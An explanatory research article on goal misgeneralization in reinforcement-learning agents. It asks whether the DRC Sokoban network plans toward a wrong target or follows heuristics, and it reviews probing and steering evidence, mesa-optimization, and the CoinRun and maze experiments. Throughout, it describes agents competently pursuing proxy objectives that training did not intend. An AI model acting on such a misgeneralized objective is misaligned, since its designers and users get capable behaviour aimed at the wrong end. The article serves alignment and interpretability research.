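# Testing whether goal misgeneralization in recurrent agents is competent planning toward a wrong target

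## What is the difference between planning toward a wrong target and misfiring heuristics?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI agent, in an environment unlike those it was trained in, keeps its skills but uses them to reach something its training did not reward. The term describes only the agent's behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different internal causes. The agent may be planning a route to the wrong target, or it may be following heuristics that led to the right target in training and now lead somewhere else.

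The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At every step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in modern work a neural network computes it. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. No one writes a goal into the network. After training, the policy runs without the reward, and the agent heads for whatever its weights lead it to.

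A recurrent network also has a memory, called its hidden state, which is an array of numbers that the network updates at each step and carries over to the next. Because the weights stay fixed after training while the hidden state keeps changing, the hidden state is the place to look for any plan the agent has for a particular puzzle. The main test case is the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), a small recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It updates its hidden state several times before each action, and it is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with.

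### Sokoban

The DRC plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. Any box can go on any target. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull boxes. If a wall or a second box blocks the push, neither the player nor the box moves. The usual training levels, from the Boxoban collection, have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area.

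Under these rules, some mistakes are permanent. A player can never get a box out of a corner, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target loses the level. Even a tempting first move, such as pushing a box straight onto a target, can block the remaining boxes. In its general form the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving it, and researchers often use it as a benchmark for planning.

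In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their agent +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. An agent that solves a four-box level in 30 steps, the median solution length in the training levels, without pushing a box off a target collects 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) list the same scheme but with a step penalty of −0.01, which would raise the total to 13.7. Both schemes reward putting boxes on targets and favor shorter solutions.

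### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Researchers test a policy off-distribution to find out what it has learned. They train the agent on one kind of level, then run it without further training on levels that differ in some systematic way. New levels from the same generator would not be enough, because features that were correlated in training would still be correlated.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used such tests to separate two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. Its new target is a proxy that coincided with the intended target in training but differs from it in the test. This can happen even if the reward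 function contains no mistake.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand by following an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which carries almost no penalty in this game. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and ran up a large negative score, even though its observations included its past rewards.

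Their definition also requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the test setting. By "capable" they mean that a little tuning, relative to learning the task from scratch, would get it to do the task well. They call this notion provisional, but it usefully excludes cases where the agent can't do the task. For example, a Sokoban agent that leaves the proper targets empty because walls seal them off has not misgeneralized. They also say that the definition does not require the model to have an internal representation of a goal, so showing that an agent meets every condition does not establish what drives its behavior.

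### Two accounts of the same wrong behaviour

Suppose a box-pushing agent is trained on levels where every target square is yellow and has a cross on it. The reward depends only on the cross, but nothing in training could reveal this, because yellow and cross always occur together. In the test levels, some squares are yellow with no cross and others have a cross on ordinary floor, and the agent neatly pushes its boxes onto the yellow ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar hypothetical agent, which learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red and then meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar maze experiment with a real agent, using colour and shape as the competing features.

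The agent's pushes count as a failure only because the reward depends on the cross, and they would have succeeded if it had depended on the colour. The error is a mismatch between what the agent does and what the designers meant, which is one reason why watching the agent fail reveals so little about its internal workings.

On the planning account, the agent represents the yellow squares as the places where boxes must end up, forms plans that would get them there, compares the plans and follows one. Its search works well but uses the wrong target.

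The two groups that study the DRC differ somewhat on what planning requires. For Bush and colleagues, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions and reserve the word "search" for generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. A network that drafts a single route and keeps repairing it could meet Bush's conditions without doing search in Taufeeque's sense.

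On the heuristics account, the agent does not search for a way to reach any target. Training has instead given it a large stock of action tendencies, such as pushing a box that stands between it and something yellow, walking round a box that stands on the wrong side, and keeping boxes out of corners that are not yellow. Yellow matters only as a trigger, and it triggers the same pushes in the test levels as it did in training. These heuristics can be elaborate. Bush and colleagues open by asking whether the DRC plans at all, or whether its planning-like behaviour comes from "complex learned heuristics".

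On an open board with one box and one yellow square, both accounts predict the same moves. Their predictions start to differ when pushing the box directly would trap it and the agent has to take it the long way round, in a layout unlike any it has practised.

### A planner with its destination built in

There is also a case in between, and findings about the DRC suggest that it may occur in practice. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how the network's weights put a route together. Some kernels, which are fixed patterns of weights, scan the picture of the board and start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Other kernels extend those segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The paper does not identify an intermediate case, but its description suggests one.

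If this were the complete mechanism, and the kernels that start the backward segments responded to yellow, the network would extend a route back from each yellow square in a test level until it met a box. The route would be a real plan, computed for that level and its walls, so the heuristics account would be wrong about it. Yet no part of the hidden state would hold a description of the goal for a search to use. Yellow squares would be destinations because weights fixed after training make paths start there.

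In one sense every trained network keeps its preferences in its weights, so the line between this case and full planning is not sharp. A full planner uses the target as a standard for comparing candidate routes, whereas in the intermediate case the target is only where a route begins. Such a network would have no stored goal to overwrite, so an experimenter would have to alter the weights or repaint the board to change what counts as a destination. This does not settle whether the DRC is such a network. Taufeeque and colleagues also found eight channels of its hidden state that mostly represent where things are on the board, especially target squares, and these could in principle do more than mark a starting point.

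### Mesa-optimizers

The planning account is close to the older idea of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well in training. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to choose among its own options is its mesa-objective. The programmers do not specify the mesa-objective. Training settles on one that produced good results in the training environment, and for the box-pusher both "cross" and "yellow" would have done so.

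This definition concerns the algorithm inside the system, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. They therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a brick trivially has a behavioural objective. The box-pusher's behavioural objective is "boxes on yellow squares" on every account above, but it has a mesa-objective only if it selects among plans by that criterion.

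Goal misgeneralization therefore does not imply a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues state this explicitly and add that their own experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues classify mesa-optimization as the type of goal misgeneralization that involves explicit search, but they agree that search is not necessary. In one of their examples, they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns before it evaluates an expression. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, the model responded by asking for the value of 6. This fits the goal "ask the user something before answering", but a habit copied from the samples is enough to explain it, without search.

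A mesa-optimizer also does not imply goal misgeneralization, since its learned objective may be the right one. Much of this distinction depends on a strict definition of mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues concede in a footnote that under a sufficiently broad definition, goal misgeneralization and misaligned mesa-optimization might become equivalent. Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Whether the DRC qualifies as a mesa-optimizer is in dispute. Taufeeque and colleagues claimed in 2025 that it does, a year after an overlapping team reported, with low confidence, that it performs no explicit search.

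### Why the difference matters

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the practical argument with an agent that learns two separate models. The transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), gives the probability of reaching state sₜ after taking action aₜ₋₁ in state sₜ₋₁. The reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), gives the reward to expect in state sₜ. PlaNet (Hafner et al., 2018) works this way. It generates many action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the rewards the reward model assigns along the way, and refines its plan accordingly.

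If the transition model improves, the agent misjudges fewer pushes and capability failures become rarer. But if the reward model scores yellow squares above crosses, the agent uses its better predictions to reach yellow squares. As a made-up example, suppose that a route to a yellow square takes ten pushes, that errors are independent, and that one wrong prediction ruins the attempt. An agent that predicts each push correctly 90% of the time arrives in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per push, it arrives in about 90%. The better model only makes the agent reach the wrong target more often, and Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful here.

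An agent made of habits does not cleanly separate knowing how boxes move from knowing where they should go. More training might strengthen its tendencies around yellow squares or replace them, and it is hard to predict which. Its behaviour would probably become less reliable as levels get stranger, whereas a good planner would keep getting boxes to its target. If a network stores its target separately from its skill at routing, correcting the target could leave the skill intact. An agent made of habits has no target to correct, so the obvious remedy is further training on levels where yellow and cross do not occur together.

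PlaNet's designers gave it a transition model and a reward model, whereas the DRC is a single network with neither built in. Ngo and colleagues allow that such a network could still plan towards internally represented goals, meaning that it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They left open how far existing model-free policies do this. Their warning applies to the DRC only to the extent that something in the network functions as a transition model.

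## Do recurrent agents plan, and how?

Nothing in the DRC's design or training requires it to predict what a push will do. If the network contains anything like a transition model, it emerged as a side effect of learning to earn reward. Researchers have looked for signs of such a model first in the agent's play and then in its hidden state.

### The network, step by step

The best-studied version is the DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and runs three ticks per action. Some earlier model-free agents had networks structured like a planning algorithm, such as tree search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built the DRC(3,3) from standard parts to test whether a general network would learn a planning procedure without that structure.

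At each time step, the network receives an image of the board with one pixel per square. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image into 32 grids, or channels, each the size of the board. A convolutional layer computes a square's new value from the values on and around it, using the same weights everywhere, so weights that detect a box beside a wall do so anywhere on the board.

The encoded board then goes to three ConvLSTM layers, which keep a separate memory for every square. Each layer has a cell state c and an output h, with 32 channels apiece, and updates them like this:

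c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h ← o ⊙ tanh(c)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The term i is new content, j sets how much of it enters the memory, f sets how much of the old memory stays, and o controls what the layer passes on. The layer computes all four from the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own previous output, using kernels three squares wide.

One pass through the three layers is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer for the next tick, so three ticks apply nine layers of computation in sequence to the same picture. A kernel three squares wide moves information only one square at a time, although the network also broadcasts averages and maxima over the whole board. Working out a long route can therefore take several time steps, and the hidden state has to hold the unfinished route between them.

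After the third tick, an output stage with 256 hidden units produces a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the reward still to come. The whole network has about 1.29 million parameters, roughly 0.8 million of them in the output stage.

Training changes the policy's weights in the direction (g − v)∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the move it made, g is the reward that followed and v is the network's earlier estimate of that reward. This makes moves that turned out better than expected more likely. The formula has no term for predicting the next board. Taufeeque and colleagues study a network trained for two billion steps on 900,000 levels. Bush and colleagues trained a separate network for 250 million steps.

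### Evidence from behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network because of its internal workings if it imitated a planning algorithm almost perfectly. They expected a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and play better when it had more time.

The DRC(3,3) did well on all of these. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set, compared with 96% for a large feed-forward network and 84% for I2A, an agent with built-in simulated look-ahead. With only 10,000 training levels, the gap between its training and test performance was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 33.5 for a DRC with one layer and one tick. Both DRCs were also tested on boards with seven boxes after training on boards with no more than four. The DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by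 just 3.5%, and the smaller DRC's fell by 18.5%.

Habits could produce much of this. A convolutional network applies what it learns about one part of the board to every other part, so good local rules would carry over to new layouts and extra boxes. But a habit is a fixed reaction to a picture, so it can't explain why the DRC does better after seeing the same picture for several steps. When the team held trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running, success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM, which has no spatial layout in its memory, did not improve.

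Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replicated the effect on their own network. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16. (Their 2025 paper reports the same 4.7% for ten repeats of the first observation.) Levels with longer solutions benefited more. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. This is probably because the network needs time to detect that a seemingly good first push would block the other boxes.

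The agent also stalls on its own. In some levels it walks in a small loop back to the same square without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The 2024 study collected 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded this "pacing" because it gives the network more ticks before it pushes a box.

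Researchers tested whether the agent walks in cycles to get more time to think. Giving it six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they made the agent stand still for as many steps as the cycle it was about to walk, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps it spent in cycles stayed roughly constant. Most cycles seem to be a way of getting time to think, though a few may be accidents.

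Extra time may help the DRC for a reason other than planning. The DRC begins each level with no memory of it, and perhaps any recurrent network needs a few steps to fill its memory before it can play well, even by habit. The plain LSTM did not improve with extra time, which counts against this explanation. But plain LSTMs were much weaker players (even a three-layer one solved only 74% of the easiest levels), so the comparison is confounded. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out what the extra ticks do.

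### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues tested each of their three conditions for planning with an experiment. If the agent forms plans, something in its activations should predict what it will do much later. If it evaluates them, it should replace poor plans with better ones. If the plans guide its actions, editing them should change where it goes.

They looked for two pieces of information about each square:

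- **Box Push Direction** gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".
- **Agent Approach Direction** gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".

These labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let each episode finish before labelling its earlier states. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the cell state. The smallest probe takes only the vector g of 32 activations that a layer holds for one square. It computes a score wₖ · g for each of the five classes, where wₖ is a learned vector for class k. With 160 weights, this probe has little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself.

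These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Expanding the input from one square to the surrounding three-by-three patch helped the raw-board probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes. So the network seems to store information about a square's future at the matching position in its memory. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing.

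Taufeeque and colleagues found that, on hard levels where greedy play fails, a similar box probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. An agent acting only on habits might well hold some information about its next push or two, but it is harder to see why it would hold accurate information about a push 50 steps away, after several boxes have moved.

The plans also improve while the board stays the same. Bush's team gave its agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in 1,000 episodes and used a probe to read the plan after every tick. They scored the readings by macro F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and weights all five classes equally, so that the many "never" squares don't dominate. The score rose over the 15 ticks. Since the board did not change, the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

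Probe readings also support the explanation of pacing. In the 2024 study, the box probe's F1 score was about 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching moments outside cycles. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 elsewhere. This suggests that the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and that the plan improves faster while it paces.

Evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is more anecdotal. In individual levels, Bush and colleagues saw the agent plan an obvious route for a box, abandon it when it turned out to be blocked, and plan a longer one. In others, the agent changed which box it planned to push to which target. It also adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a level. Bush and colleagues describe this part of their work as qualitative, and we cannot tell from pictures of a changing plan what standard the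 agent used to change it.

Readable plans and the benefit from thinking steps also appeared together during training. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training, the better the probes could read the plan, the more additional levels the agent solved with five thinking steps. Both measures could rise because the agent gets better at Sokoban, so the correlation is weaker evidence than an edit that changes what the agent does.

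### Forcing the agent to take the long way round

Bush's team designed levels for their edits, each with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent had to walk to the region where the boxes and targets were. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets and the agent could push the fourth to its target by either route. The researchers made 25 levels of each type and turned them into 200 by rotating and reflecting them. Without the edits, the agent took the short route.

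To make the network represent a square as belonging to class k, they added the probe's vector for that class, wₖ, to the activations g at that square, giving g′ = g + wₖ. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route at every step, and a direction vector to a single square to start the agent or the box along the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

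| Layer edited | Long walk: probe vectors | Long walk: random vectors | Long push: probe vectors | Long push: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in the walking levels, but their results varied widely. At layer 3, the mean was 28% and the standard deviation was 38 points. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can spoil it, leaving only the long route. The box-pushing result at layer 3 is more convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

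The researchers wrote only the beginning of the long route into the network, and in the examples they show, the decoded plan changed to follow the rest of that route within a few steps. Hand-made levels with two routes are a fairly easy test, though, because an agent driven by habit might also keep going once nudged onto the only other path.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried something harder. They edited plans at arbitrary moments in difficult standard levels, about 24,000 data points in all. Their edit makes the smallest change to the activations h that brings the probe's score up to a chosen value α:

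h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here p is the probe's vector for the desired direction. For the direction probes, the researchers also set the scores of the competing classes to zero. Edits to a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped the box, and the success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Edits using the agent-direction probe succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% on the more generous count.

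The low figure for the agent's own movements need not contradict the 98.8% in the hand-made levels, because the tests differ a great deal. The agent's walking plan matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and the harder test did not exclude moments when it was. The stronger effect of the box edits suggests that the boxes' route comes first and the agent's movements mostly follow from it. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

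### How the network builds a route

Probes can detect a plan but don't reveal how the network makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the three layers by hand and found that many can be read without a probe. In these path channels, high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. Twenty channels represent box movements, ten represent the agent's movements and 29 combine several directions.

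Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first push.

The remaining 37 channels include eight that pass the next move to the output stage, eight that mostly mark objects on the board, and 21 with no clear meaning. To test this grouping, the researchers erased a group's memory from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation. Erasing the memory in the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

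Editing path channels directly also worked better than editing through probes. Editing box channels steered the agent to an alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probes. Editing agent channels did so in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the agent probes. The probes apparently gave some weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

The 2025 paper shows how the channels and kernels produce a route, using a board where a box can reach a target by two equally good routes. The three-by-three patch below is a simplified version with made-up coordinates and open floor on all sides. Each entry gives the direction in which the box would leave that square.

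| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | box: down or right | right | down |
| **Row 2** | down | | down |
| **Row 3** | right | right | target |

On the first time step, the encoder's kernels start short segments at the box and near the target. At the box, they activate "down" and "right". Near the target, they activate "right" in row 3, column 2 and "down" in row 2, column 3, because one more push from either square would put the box on the target.

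Extension kernels in the recurrent layers then lengthen these segments one square at a time. A forward kernel extends "down" from the box to row 2, column 1. A backward kernel extends "right" from row 3, column 2 to row 3, column 1. Turning kernels, which connect different directions, join the two segments at the corner. The same process happens in mirror image on the other route. Turning kernels have smaller weights than straight ones, so segments tend to continue straight for as long as possible.

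Negative contributions from the encoder and the target-marking channels keep the segments from extending past the target, and others stop them at walls. The network now has two complete routes, and because "down" and "right" are both active at the box, it must select one.

At each square, an active short-term path channel suppresses the channels for other directions, so a slight advantage grows until one direction wins. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In their example, the weights slightly favour "down", which breaks the tie at the box by the end of the second time step. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

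To push the box down, the agent must first stand above it and then move down, so an agent channel copies the "down" entries of the box's route one square higher. Other kernels extend a walking path from the agent to that point. The next-move channels pick out the entry at the agent's square, and the output stage turns it into an action. After each move, the new picture cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

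Each of these kernels on its own is no more sophisticated than a habit. Their combined output depends on the whole layout, because a wall or a target many squares away can change the direction at the box's square.

### Dropping a bad route

The open-floor example has no obstacles. Taufeeque and colleagues followed a case with walls on a 20-by-20 board. A segment growing backwards from the target reached a fork and continued straight because the straight kernels were stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall.

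Walls produce strongly negative activity in the path channels. The kernels that had built the segment carried this negative activity back along it, until the straight option at the fork weakened and the alternative replaced it. The new segment met the one growing from the box, completing the route. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

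They repeated this edit at suitable moments in 512 levels. It prevented the expected pruning in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other purposes that negative activity serves in short-term channels, such as competition between directions and avoiding pushes that trap a box.

This partly meets the condition in Ngo and colleagues' argument. The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative activity at walls encodes that some pushes are impossible. The 2025 paper claims only "some components of a transition model". Whether building and repairing routes in this way counts as search depends on how the network compares the alternatives.

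### How far the findings reach

Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed one trained network in detail, but they found similar main parts in others. They trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and labelled the channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves. On the original network, this method agreed only moderately with the hand-made labels for box and agent channels (an F1 score of 73.7%). Across the five networks, it found an average of about 27 box channels and seven agent channels. All five networks had similar extension kernels. In the main text, they also report winner-takes-all kernels in all four new networks, but in the appendix they report only that most networks show the characteristic pattern.

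There is less evidence from other designs. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in DRCs that run only one tick per action, in a feed-forward ResNet that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found a causal plan representation in a ResNet. Repeated ticks appear not to be essential for good play, since Guez and colleagues found that a network with nine stacked layers and no repeated ticks eventually beat the DRC(3,3) on medium-difficulty levels, 94% to 91.5%. But the account of how kernels build, prune and select routes comes from the DRC(3,3) in Sokoban. Its convolutional memory lines up with the board, and a network without that layout could well have learned something else.

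Most recently, Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of AI research agents the same kind of trained Sokoban-playing network and asked whether it formed internal plans. The groups had no access to the internet or the published answers. On average, they recovered 8.33 of 11 findings that the evaluators had drawn from Bush's paper. They did best at finding predictive representations and missed that routes grow from both boxes and targets. This modestly supports the probing results, but the language models behind the groups came out after Bush's paper, so their training data may have included its findings, and Chung is an author of both papers.

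None of these experiments separated the intended target from a proxy. The agents pushed boxes to the squares that training had rewarded, so the findings concern how the DRC reaches a target and do not establish what makes something a target for it.

Parts of the algorithm also remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, works on a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the network decides when to switch. They also cannot explain why moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes it choose a different plan for no good reason. They attribute such choices to heuristics. If they are right, the planning and heuristics accounts both describe the DRC, which builds routes for the current level but sometimes uses heuristics to choose between them.

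## What did the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization show, and what did they leave open?

Earlier experiments with other agents separated the intended target from a proxy, but the researchers were trying to demonstrate goal misgeneralization and did not search the agents for plans. Langosco and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2022. Two of their environments came from earlier proposals for studying misaligned mesa-optimizers. Matthew Barnett had suggested a game with keys and chests in a 2019 post titled "A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment", and Evan Hubinger had suggested a maze experiment in 2020. Langosco and colleagues did not claim to have found a mesa-optimizer.

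Unlike the DRC, the agents were also feedforward networks, and they received only the current picture of the game. If such an agent plans, it has to work out the plan again from every new picture. This is possible, since Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a feedforward Sokoban player. But the agent has no hidden state in which a plan could improve while the board stays the same, so these experiments don't show how a recurrent planner behaves when its target is wrong.

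The games came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. Most agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as skilfully as before. For comparison, a conference presentation by Langosco and colleagues also shows a capability failure in this game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's picture.

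The researchers then trained more agents with the coin moved in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of the levels, which would be about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Moving it in more levels helped further.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Even agents trained without moved coins missed a moved coin less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin seems to have attracted them slightly.

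Later work measured how often the agent gets the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the whole difference. These scores are not comparable with those in the 2022 paper, which used a different baseline. In one level, the agent missed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

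Both accounts can explain all this. On the planning account, the agent's target is the far right of the level, and it works out how to get past each obstacle on the way. On the heuristics account, it has learned to press right, jump at gaps and dodge monsters, and these habits take it to the far right without the agent representing any target. The 2% result doesn't help decide between them, because a few moved coins could either correct a target or reward a habit of jumping at coins.

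Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary repair method from Aligned AI, the company where some of them work. The method gathered images from 50 levels with moved coins and, without new reward information, produced two guesses about what the training reward had been for. A person then picked the guess that favoured the coin. After 100,000 more training steps on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping at the wall.

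Those extra steps were one two-thousandth of the original training. The agent apparently had most of the skills it needed, which fits Shah and colleagues' condition that a little tuning should be enough. We would expect such quick relearning if the agent stored its target separately from its skills. But every successful training episode had ended with the agent touching a coin, so the extra training could also have strengthened a weak habit of approaching coins.

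Langosco and colleagues did not test the agent on a level where the only way to the far right starts with a long walk to the left. An agent that habitually presses right should get stuck on such a level, while a planner should take the detour.

### The wall that the agent could walk through

Another test the researchers ran on the CoinRun agent bears directly on whether the agent has a single inner objective. They trained all their Procgen agents with PPO, which gives the network two outputs on top of shared layers. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates the reward still to come, like v in the DRC's training rule. After training, the actor's output alone determines what the agent does.

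The researchers first measured what the critic's estimate depended on. They recorded the estimate for 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels affected the estimate most. The end wall's pixels affected it at least as much as the coin's, although this calculation alone does not show that the coin had no effect. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the end of the level, where the coin had always been.

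They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. If the actor were seeking the states the critic rated highest, the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall.

In a single training run, the reward was for the coin, the critic's estimate tracked the wall, and the actor moved right. The researchers call the actor's proxy a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Because the critic's estimate did not guide the actor's choices, the result counts against the simplest version of the planning account, in which one learned objective both rates situations and guides the choice of moves.

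The test rules out the wall as the actor's target, but the actor could still have another, such as getting as far right as possible. An agent planning toward that target would walk through the wall, and so would an agent that only had a habit of moving right, so the test does not show that the actor has a target.

The critic's lower estimates beyond the wall may only reflect how the network responds to unfamiliar images. Training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin, so neither output was trained on what lies past the wall. Even so, a planner that used the critic to rate its options would have had a reason to turn back, and the agent never did.

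The same caution applies to the DRC, which also produces its moves and its reward estimate from one output stage. Finding that the estimate rises near yellow squares would not by itself show that the agent chooses its moves to reach them.

Later writers still describe the CoinRun result in terms of a goal. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the agent learned "go to the end of the level". "Move right" fits the wall test better, because the agent did not stay at the end when it could go further.

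### Two mazes

The agent in the first maze experiment learned to go to a location, whereas the CoinRun agent had learned to go in a direction. The agent was a mouse that had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the size of the region. Although the cheese was then often near the corner rather than in it, the agents still relied on location until the region became quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, and it contrasts with CoinRun, where moving a small number of coins made a big difference. The two results don't necessarily conflict, however, because the moved coins could be anywhere in a level, whereas the cheese stayed near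 its corner.

These mazes are better evidence of route-finding than CoinRun. The program builds them with Kruskal's algorithm, which creates no loops, so there is exactly one route between any two points. The route to the upper right corner may well lead down or left for a while, and an agent that only moved up and right would end up in dead ends. On the planning account, the agent finds the route from the picture of the maze. On the heuristics account, it relies on a larger set of habits than in CoinRun, including some for recognising dead ends, which a convolutional network could plausibly learn.

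The researchers reported where the agent went, but not how its success changed with the length of the route or the number of misleading turns. An agent relying on short-range habits should fail more often as these increase. The researchers also didn't check whether the network represented later turns before the agent reached them, though others have since studied a similar maze network and steered it by editing its activations.

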